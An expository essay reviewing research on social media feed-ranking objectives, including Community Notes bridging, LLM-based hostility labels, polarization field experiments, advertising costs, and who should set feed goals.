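A platform that collects likes, replies, viewing times and complaints still has to decide how much weight to give each. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to derive these weights from data on Twitter's notifications, such as alerts that people a user followed had liked a tweet.

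They assumed that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and that the company never observes this directly. They then chose an anchor, one behaviour whose relation to value they were prepared to assume. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed users never do on a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how button presses can help estimate how often an open or a retweet means that the user valued the notification. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.6% of all the notifications they open, then 0.6 ÷ 2, or 30%, of the opened notifications were unwanted and 70% were valued. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, then 95% of those were valued.

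The full method relies on three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whether people value a notification affects how likely they are to press the button, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing the button does not affect the other recorded behaviours. This is reasonable if it is usually the last thing people do.
- Once somebody has pressed the button, knowing whether they opened the notification first says nothing more about whether they valued it.

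The researchers also had to estimate how people treat notifications they don't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random and others chosen by an algorithm. The researchers assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the others. Zero is almost certainly too low for the random ones, since a random notification will sometimes interest someone.

They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, starting from a 50% chance that a user valued any given notification. Some of the results follow.

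| What the user did | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it inside the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 77% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

Unlike a formula that adds up separate weights, the model can also learn from combinations of behaviors. If people opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the estimate rose to 91%. If they were already in the app when they clicked, a long stay left it at 64%, presumably because they would have stayed anyway.

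Simpler versions of the model failed. One treated all the behaviours as unrelated except through value, which is unrealistic, and produced negative probabilities for most of them. Another allowed for the steps that Twitter's design required, such as opening a notification before replying, but most behaviours then lowered the estimated chance of value instead of raising it. The researchers found that people were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see what it was first. In the invented example, suppose people press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they have opened, instead of 2%. If 30% of opened notifications are unwanted, people will press it on 1.2% of those they open. Dividing by the 2% figure would then imply that 60% were unwanted, twice the true share. The final model avoids this error by allowing for the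 link between opening a notification and pressing the button.

The 93% for replies deserves suspicion because other evidence from the same platform shows that people often reply to posts that conflict with their values. In this model, someone who replies angrily but never presses "See less often" counts as having valued the tweet. The anchor determines what "value" means, which here is roughly "didn't ask for less". The researchers considered using likes as an anchor but noted that people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

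They deliberately reported no engagement results, since a measure of value ought to differ from engagement. Instead they checked whether the estimates made sense, for instance whether a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a click. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers or test a feed that used them, so it is unknown whether users would prefer such a feed.

### Feeds ranked by the values users choose

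Designers who choose an anchor are still the ones deciding what counts as value. In the experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users decided instead. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and wealth. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's ranking score was the weighted sum of its value scores.

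Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post rated 4 for caring and 0 for wealth scores 4, while one rated 2 for caring and 6 for wealth scores −1.

The researchers checked the model's labels on 4,562 posts that people had also rated. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while an individual rater's scores differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points. The labels were about as good as one person's opinion, so people could still disagree considerably with the label on any one post.

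In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed and ranked them by one of the values that person held most strongly. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 from X's, without labels, and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for concrete values, such as caring (about 90%), and no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people.

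In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, some up to five, and some all 19. People recognised their own feed less often once they moved more than one slider, but moving even more sliders made little difference.

The 47 people who could use every slider mostly chose settings that fitted their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their feeds gained much more content about the welfare of others than about personal success. This is some evidence that people would ask for a less self-centred feed than the one they get.

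However, people may recognise a feed without preferring it, and each person used the sliders in only one session. The researchers say a longer study is needed to learn whether people would choose such a feed over the usual one. Some participants found the 19 sliders overwhelming. Few people use even simple controls, so probably even fewer would use these sliders outside a paid experiment.

The scoring also gives a post 0 for caring whether it contradicts caring or has nothing to do with it. A video mocking a homeless man and a recipe for soup could both score 0, and increasing the weight on caring would not separate them. Posts that express some value tend to rank higher whichever sliders people move, so the feed may become more earnest than its users intended.

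Somebody who turns tradition up and tolerance down in a feed like this could also see more posts that match their outlook and fewer that challenge it. The simulated Twitter timeline based on people's stated wishes similarly removed tweets from the other political side. The researchers suggest limiting how far one user can move a value from its usual level among all users, or including widely appreciated posts that express opposing values. Either step would partly override what the user asked for, so a company would need a justification other than that user's wishes.

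## Building social goals into the ranking function

A feed based on the values its users choose still doesn't account for other people. A company that wants less hostility between groups, or more readers for local news, has to represent that goal as a number the ranking system can use. It can add the number to the ranking score, use it as a constraint, or apply it in a separate step after the main model has run.

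### Weights, limits and reranking

Suppose a feed has room for two of the three posts below. Each post's score is its predicted engagement minus a weight times its hostility rating. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Hostility | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

With a weight of 0.5 the feed shows A and B, and with a weight of 2 it shows C and B. The weight is the number of points of engagement the company will give up to avoid one point of hostility. Post A is 2 points more engaging than post B and 3 points more hostile, so B overtakes A once the weight exceeds two thirds. Leaving hostility out of the formula is the same as setting its weight to zero.

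The company might instead set a limit and show the most engaging pair of posts whose average hostility is at most 1. Only B and C qualify, with 15 points of engagement, compared with 18 for A and B. Raising the limit to 2 would also allow A and C, with 17 points. The fair-exposure rule for search results was a constraint of this kind. A limit keeps the social outcome steady, while the amount of engagement given up varies. On a day when nearly every popular post is hostile, a strict limit could greatly reduce the feed's engagement, whereas with a fixed weight the feed would become more hostile.

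Reranking reorders the main model's output without changing the model, using either a weight or a limit. It doesn't require access to the main model, so a newspaper can add it to software it bought, and researchers can add it to a platform they don't control. But a reranker can't show an item that the main model didn't pass on.

### A newspaper's mix of topics

Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, designed a reranker for publishers who want their recommendations to follow an editorial mix of subjects. For each article it calculates:

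new chance = old chance × (target share of the category ÷ current share of the category)

The reranker multiplies each story's chance of being chosen by the share editors want for its category, divided by the category's current share of recommendations. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose crime makes up 36% of what the model recommends and the editors want 18%, while opinion makes up 2% and they want 4%. The reranker halves the chance for every crime story and doubles it for every opinion piece. If a reader has a 6% chance of choosing a crime story and a 2% chance of choosing an opinion piece, those chances become 3% and 4% before rescaling, so the opinion piece moves ahead. A devoted crime reader who started at 20% and 2% gets 10% and 4%, and still sees crime first. Editors can soften the change by blending the old and new chances.

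Kruse and colleagues tried this on click records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The adjusted ranking predicted clicks slightly better than the original when the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, but generally worse when the target was an equal share for every category. So an editorial goal doesn't always reduce engagement, though nobody has yet tried this reranker on live readers.

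The method changed individual readers' lists only modestly. On a measure where 0 means a reader's top ten exactly match the editors' mix, the average fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best. An older method, which builds each list one article at a time to match that mix, reached 0.50.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across camps

Bridging tries to find posts that help opposing groups understand each other by favouring items that people who usually disagree both approve of. It relies on people's reactions because nobody can count such posts directly, as a newspaper can count its crime stories.

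The best-known example of bridging is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The software uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Community Notes applies bridging on a small scale because it doesn't order the feed, but it has run for years, and X publishes its code and data.

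Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the user intercept, which is high for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note intercept, which captures how helpful the note is once the model has allowed for everything else.
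- f_u and f_n are the user factor and the note factor. They place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side.

Nobody tells the software who is on the left or the right. It works out the factors from who tends to rate alike.

The software chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty weight is five times as large for intercepts, the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

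To see the effect in a small case, suppose that raters in one camp have a factor of −1, raters in the other have +1, and μ + i_u = 0.5 for everyone. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If we hold the raters' values fixed and solve for the note's, we get these results.

| Ratings from the −1 camp | Ratings from the +1 camp | Share approving | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
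| None | 4 of 4 approve | 100% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0 of 2 approve | 8 of 8 approve | 80% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 of 2 approve | 2 of 2 approve | 100% | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The ratings in the top row could mean that the note is good or simply that it suits one camp. The model mostly uses the explanation with the smaller penalty, attributing five sixths of the approval to viewpoint. The note in the middle row has eight approvals, but viewpoint explains every rating, and a hundred more approvals from the same camp would leave the note intercept at about zero. Viewpoint can't explain the four approvals in the bottom row, because it would predict opposite ratings from the two camps, so only the note intercept can account for them.

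In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note to everyone if its intercept was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. Of the three notes above, only the last would appear.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes on random samples of its users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that had simply won 84% of the votes. But Twitter used that survey to select the algorithm, so 41% is probably an overestimate. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

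### The price of waiting for both sides

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 80% of a post's engagement happened before its note became visible. Meta's version of the system publishes only 6% of proposed notes.

Part of the delay comes from the penalty on intercepts. In X's current version, the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's ratings average 0.5 after the model has allowed for who gave them, nine ratings produce a score of only 0.25, and the note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty protects against a few friends voting a note through, but a good note on a little-seen post may never qualify.

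Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes that had passed every other main test and failed only on the intercept. A third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. But many would never have received those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

Coverage is also worse in smaller languages. The study *Community Notes* (2025) found that 10.9% of notes earned a helpful rating in languages with more than 1,000 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none that earned that rating.

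The notes that do appear are usually accurate. Medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be correct, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Twitter's designers preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones, and the system seems to have worked as they intended. The same paper reports that note writers often rely on professional fact-checkers, so a platform that cut its spending on fact-checkers because volunteers were doing the work might deprive the volunteers of their sources.

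Laprevotte tested a faster rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule compares the evidence for notes on eight measures, including the amount of support and opposition from each camp. It publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong on every measure as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. Using the rule alongside X's own decisions would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. When X asked some users to rate randomly chosen notes, 86% of their ratings of the extra notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X published. The rule was typically about an hour faster than X for notes that both would publish.

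The gain in speed changes how people could cheat. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24% of the notes it targeted under X's rule, but only 6% with the new rule added. Five accounts working together could push through 4% of their targeted notes under X's rule and 18% with the new rule added. Requiring agreement between camps doesn't prevent cheating, since people can rate like the other camp for a while before voting for the note they care about.

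### Turning a survey scale into a label

Bridging needs ratings from both camps, and most posts never get them. Another approach is to use an AI model to assess whether each post's content is likely to damage something society values. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) based this assessment on a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes. They call the result a societal objective function.

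The scale has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased judgement of political facts

The scale measures people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues wrote rules for judging how far a post would encourage each attitude in its readers. For dislike of opponents, a rater checks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one, and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings, one for each attitude, add up to a total between 8 and 24.

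Two members of the team rated 405 political posts from Facebook and agreed closely. They then gave the same rules to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals on 200 posts that the team had not used to refine the instructions. Agreement varied a lot between the parts of the total. It was slightly worse than chance on support for undemocratic practices, because 99% of the posts contained none. The total is therefore a better measure of common faults, such as insults, than of the rare posts that attack democracy outright.

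To test the label, Jia and colleagues had 1,380 Democrats and Republicans read 60 political posts in a mock feed and then rate how warmly they felt toward the other party's supporters on a 100-degree scale. The table shows how each feed changed dislike of the other side, compared with a feed ranked by engagement.

| Feed | Change in dislike (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Posts with high totals at the bottom | −5.0 |
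| Posts with high totals replaced | −4.5 |
| Posts with high totals behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal space for both parties' posts | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Chronological | −4.8 |
| No feed at all | −8.1 |

People spent about as long on the feed that moved these posts to the bottom as on the engagement-ranked one, and were no less satisfied with it. The warnings made people feel that the site threatened free speech. When the researchers repeated the test with 558 people, using GPT-4's labels, dislike was 5.5 degrees lower than with the engagement-ranked feed.

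The chronological feed did as well as the feeds that used the new label. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ranking political posts by engagement makes people colder towards opponents more strongly than the claim that the label improves on chronological order. Meta's much longer experiment found no such benefit from a chronological feed, but its participants saw few political posts, while the mock feed contained only political posts.

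### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) then applied the same label to people's real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X, used a language model to label the political posts, and reordered them before they appeared. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. X was not involved in the study.

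In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, added extra ones for others, and made no changes for comparison groups. Before the changes, hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what people saw.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
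|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth when asked inside the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger when asked inside the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The effects in the two directions were opposite and nearly equal in size, which makes a fluke less likely. The effects were also similar for both parties, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the margins of error are wide, and the gain of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

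Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement and suggest that a company could make this change at little cost, but their evidence for this is weak. When shown fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.2% of the posts they saw instead of 5.0%, and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a platform would treat a real one-sixth drop in likes as a serious problem.

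### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique on a larger scale. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, selected three with help from a panel of experts, and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied one of the five rankings, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of each of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election.

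| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Add news | Inserted articles on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | Raised posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Promote bridging | Only raised the constructive posts | Not significant |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take an unexpected side | Not significant |
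| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |

The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the direction of less polarization. Together, the rankings lowered a polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines warmth ratings with how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 degrees.

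The Challenge's 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, though Stray and colleagues treat the two results as a sign that such effects replicate. The 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is true of X but not of the other two. The increase on X shows that its existing ranking had not maximized use. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

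People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of this decline. Both replaced or diluted posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, and news is often depressing. There was no effect on well-being, support for partisan violence or empathy with the other side. People didn't know more about current events either, even if they got extra news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

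Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers named in advance changed significantly, and the fall in polarization narrowly met the usual 5% threshold. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at that level. All five estimates pointed the same way, which is reassuring, but they share a comparison group, so they are not five separate confirmations.

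### Beliefs about other people

Feeds could also affect society by misleading people about what others think. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets anyone build a feed. They could therefore control the whole ranking, whereas a browser extension can only rearrange what the platform sends. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one showed less from politically extreme and very prolific users.

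After the election, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological one. People who used it were about 5 points less accurate about what their peers considered acceptable in political discussion. Surprisingly, they underestimated how tolerant their peers were of toxic posts. They also enjoyed Bluesky less, and the engagement feed made them think that each side disliked the other more.

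The feed with fewer extreme users improved people's accuracy without reducing their enjoyment, but it did not significantly change animosity. It contained only 6–7% less divisive and emotional content than the engagement feed, whereas Piccardi and colleagues had removed 91% of the hostile posts. This smaller reduction may explain much of the difference in results.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) directly compared bridging with other objectives. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the experiment. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, and the researchers used the votes to build feeds of three posts. Another 1,000 people gave their opinions on the topics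 before and after reading a feed.

Participants who saw posts approved by their own political side, much as a personalised engagement feed would show them, ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other group. Posts approved by both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Another method selected posts predicted to improve the group's accuracy, and people who read them made better factual judgements than those who saw random or engagement-ranked posts.

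Participants nevertheless rated the personalised feed as more insightful. A company that ranked posts by users' ratings of insight would have moved towards the feed that misled users most. This is a strong reason not to rely on item-level surveys for social goals. However, reading three posts and immediately answering a questionnaire is very different from daily use, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of these changes would last until the following week.

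### Are the effects too small to matter?

The effect of 0.027 standard deviations is small, and other methods reduce polarization more at first. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that one-off exercises, such as talking to an opponent, reduce it by 5.4 degrees on average. It argues that ranking is still worth using because those effects wear off, while a company can leave a ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to every user at once.

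Stray and colleagues also expect that a platform would get larger effects than they did. They could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts with friends, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently if every feed rewarded them for it.

The point about phones is convincing, since participants who scrolled on a phone got no treatment. The point about writers is less certain, because nobody was writing posts to please the classifier during the trials. If a platform adopted it, publicists would learn which phrases score well, and politely worded contempt might replace insults. Jia and colleagues warn that people could also put text in posts to mislead the model. Some members of the Challenge team are now building ranking software for Bluesky, which may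 give a first indication of how writers respond.

### Whose politics does the classifier carry?

People write the rules for the label, and a language model with its own biases applies them. Jia and colleagues accept that models may misread the language of particular communities, and they recommend monitoring the labels and trying human ones first. They defend the approach mainly by arguing that every feed favours some values anyway, and that people can at least inspect and change written rules.

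In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's suggested videos, using the viewing histories of 97 Americans. When the instructions asked only for a good match with the viewer's history, the models narrowed the range of political views. Two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. The third didn't, apparently because its developer had trained it to decline most openly partisan requests. A platform that switched to another supplier's model could therefore change the politics of its feed even if it kept the same instructions.

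Instructing the three models to broaden the range of views and demote extreme videos greatly reduced the problem in all of them, and the resulting order still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's own. But the two people who first labelled videos as extreme or conspiratorial agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the videos the researchers' classifier flagged, 38% had a different final human label, which would give their creators good grounds for complaint.

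Jia and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues both report that their feeds worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. This is evidence about how the feeds affected readers, but not about whether they treated posts by each party's supporters equally. A classifier could demote twice as many posts by one party's supporters and still leave readers in both parties feeling warmer toward the other.

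Bridging avoids some of this, because nobody has to define hostility and the camps are inferred from people's ratings. But Community Notes models only one line of division. If the two main camps share a prejudice against a small religious minority, a note that expresses it can win approval from both.

### When hostility has a point

Under Jia and colleagues' rules, a post gets 2 out of 3 for "support for undemocratic practices" if it is emotional or exaggerated, even if it supports nothing undemocratic. An angry post about officials closing polling stations in a poor district could therefore get a worse score than a calm one defending the closures. A platform that demoted such angry posts would penalize strong language even when the conflict deserves it, and would help whoever benefits from public indifference.

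Stray and colleagues reply that disagreement is a normal part of democracy, and that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. So they measured dislike, empathy and support for violence, and did not count agreement on policy as a success. But their most effective method of reordering posts demoted moral outrage regardless of its cause.

A narrower label might do less damage. Piccardi and colleagues examined which of the eight kinds of post predicted colder feelings, and three stood out: dislike of opponents, opposition to working with them, and biased judgement of facts. A feed could demote only those three, though the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

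Reducing hostility between parties may also do little to protect democracy. Stray and colleagues cite scholars who find little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Consistent with that view, Jia and colleagues reduced partisan dislike without changing support for undemocratic practices, and the Challenge reduced polarization without changing support for violence. People may reasonably want a less bitter society for its own sake, but these trials don't show that a feed that reduces hostility also protects democracy.

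### Can extra terms repair a system that learns from engagement?

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that adding terms to an engagement formula can't protect certain values. Ranking systems learn mostly from quick emotional reactions, because these are frequent and easy to predict. The content they show then influences users' later behaviour, which becomes new training data, and small early differences grow. In the MusicLab experiment, people chose among unknown songs listed by number of downloads. Different songs became hits in groups that started out identical, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success.

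On this view, the feedback loop itself narrows tastes and causes runaway popularity, so adding a "diversity" term to the score doesn't address the cause. Lerman calls for limits on the loop and on optimisation rather than a better-balanced formula.

The example with three posts shows how a fixed weight can fail in this way. Suppose hostile posts keep getting replies, and after a few months the model's engagement prediction for post A has risen from 10 to 17. With a weight of 2 on hostility, A now scores 9 and returns to the top. A limit on average hostility would still keep it out. But engineers can also raise the weight when they see this happening, so the example supports regular checks as much as limits.

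Lerman offers a theory without a new experiment and calls the Challenge's result promising but limited in scope. The Challenge can't settle the question because its extension worked on top of feeds whose models kept learning from everyone's engagement. Stray and colleagues hope that a platform would get larger effects through the same loop, since people who see less hostility would post less of it, and their friends would then see less too.

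Brady and colleagues have some evidence on this, but it supports neither side. After eight weeks, people with the engagement feed were not measurably more likely to engage with divisive or toxic posts, nor were people with the alternative feed measurably less likely to. The study could rule out large changes in behaviour but not small ones, which might still build up over years. Toxic engagement was also highly concentrated, with 5% of participants responsible for 75% of it, so a feedback loop could operate through a few very active people even if the average user hardly changed. To test for this, a platform could change the ranking for entire language communities, leave it unchanged for comparable ones, and track what people post as well as what they see.

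## Who chooses the objective, and what makes a platform adopt it

Outsiders have built rankings that include a social goal and tested them on real feeds, but those results don't oblige a platform to adopt one. Adoption depends on what the change would cost and whether anyone outside the company has the authority to demand it.

### When a better objective costs money

Platforms that sell advertising usually earn less from a user who reads fewer posts, because feeds place adverts among the posts and advertisers pay for each appearance or click. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) gives this as a reason to suspect that platforms favour engaging but harmful content.

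Some improvements cause no lasting loss that a company can detect. Facebook set the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero without losing activity, and when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, it made up for any lost use within three months. A company that cares only about profit should make such changes as soon as it finds them, but it has less reason to make a change that permanently reduces use.

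Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effect of hiding toxic text from users. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, who installed a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks, without telling them.

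A model estimated what share of human raters would call each post, comment or reply toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave the discussion. The extension hid any item for which that estimate was above 30%. This removed 7% of the items in these users' browsers and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
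| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9%) |
| Adverts seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Adverts seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of what users wrote on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of what users wrote on Twitter | −25% |

Facebook charged about $6.72 per thousand adverts at the time, so showing 2.3 fewer adverts a day would cost it roughly 1.5 cents per user each day, or $5.60 a year. With 100 million such users, that would be $560 million a year. To make up for showing 27% fewer adverts, Facebook would have to charge 37% more for each one. Advertisers might pay more to appear beside civil posts, but the researchers doubt they would pay enough. Twitter's advert prices fell by more than half in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover worried many advertisers, but by 2024 they were higher than before.

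The size of the loss is uncertain. The percentage drop in adverts on Facebook was three times the drop in time spent there, which is odd if adverts appear at a steady rate. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found only small changes in use, some up and some down, so the loss may depend heavily on what replaces the hidden posts.

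Much of the extra time on other websites went to social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors. That loss would presumably shrink if every platform did the same at once, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all. The risk of losing users' time to competitors is also a reason to doubt that more competition, which the remedies in the Google search case rely on, would improve feeds in this respect.

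People who spend less time on a site aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though doing so earned them nothing. They also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. By contrast, people found posts with profanity more entertaining than clean versions and didn't ask for more money to read them. The result for hateful posts is only suggestive, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dropped welfare from the abstract of their May 2026 revision but kept the findings on time, adverts and other websites.

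Users who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it, which benefits everyone who reads their posts. A company that considered only its advertising revenue would ignore this benefit and hide less of this content than would be best for society.

### Who should pick the goal

A company willing to give up some revenue for social goals would still have to choose which goals to pursue. A feed that demotes moral outrage makes some political movements less visible, and one that promotes established news outlets disadvantages new ones. Whoever sets the ranking weights has power over what millions of people read, and good intentions don't make that power legitimate. Proposals for sharing that power differ in who decides and in what happens when people disagree.

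| Who decides | How they settle disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Managers decide, often after launch tests | Users can do little except leave |
| Designers working with affected groups | They discuss a design until most can accept it | Organisers choose whom to invite |
| A panel of citizens drawn by lot | Members hear evidence, discuss it and vote | Small minorities can lose every vote |
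| Each user, choosing among outside rankings | People don't have to agree | People outside the feed have no say |

Letting a company choose its own objective has practical advantages, since its staff can see the data and fix a fault within days. But when Facebook's researchers wanted to remove the component that boosted long chains of reshares, Mark Zuckerberg could limit the change without explaining himself to anyone outside the company. Even when companies consult users, they can try survey questions until one supports the policy they prefer.

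In co-design, the people a ranking affects help to design it. For a video app, they might include teenagers, parents, moderators and small creators. They would probably notice problems that engineers miss, but the results depend heavily on who takes part. Nearly everyone at the workshop on values for recommenders, for instance, lived in the United States.

People also know more about what they want from a feed than about how to get it. Two of the young adults in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Participants can set the aims, but they need experts to identify which ranking would achieve those aims.

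A citizens' panel works somewhat like a jury. The organisers draw members by lot, pay for their time and let them question experts. The members might then vote on something as specific as the weight a feed should put on avoiding hostile posts. Suppose 40 of 100 members want a weight of 0, 35 want 1 and 25 want 6. The average answer is 1.85 and the median, or middle answer, is 1. If the 25 exaggerate and ask for 10, the average rises to 2.85 but the median stays at 1. Using the median therefore discourages exaggeration, but it also ignores how strongly people feel, and the 25 members who want a high weight may be the ones who receive most of the abuse.

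A panel chosen by lottery can leave out a small group entirely. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have no member on about 13% of 100-person panels. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but they then have to decide which groups deserve them.

### Rankings built by outsiders

Another proposal lets users choose among rankings from different providers, so they don't all have to agree on one. Bluesky works this way. Anyone can run a program called a feed generator. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky's servers request an ordered list of posts from the program, then fetch and display them. Users can save several feeds and switch between them, and the person who runs each feed decides what it is for. The Bluesky election experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) relied on this openness.

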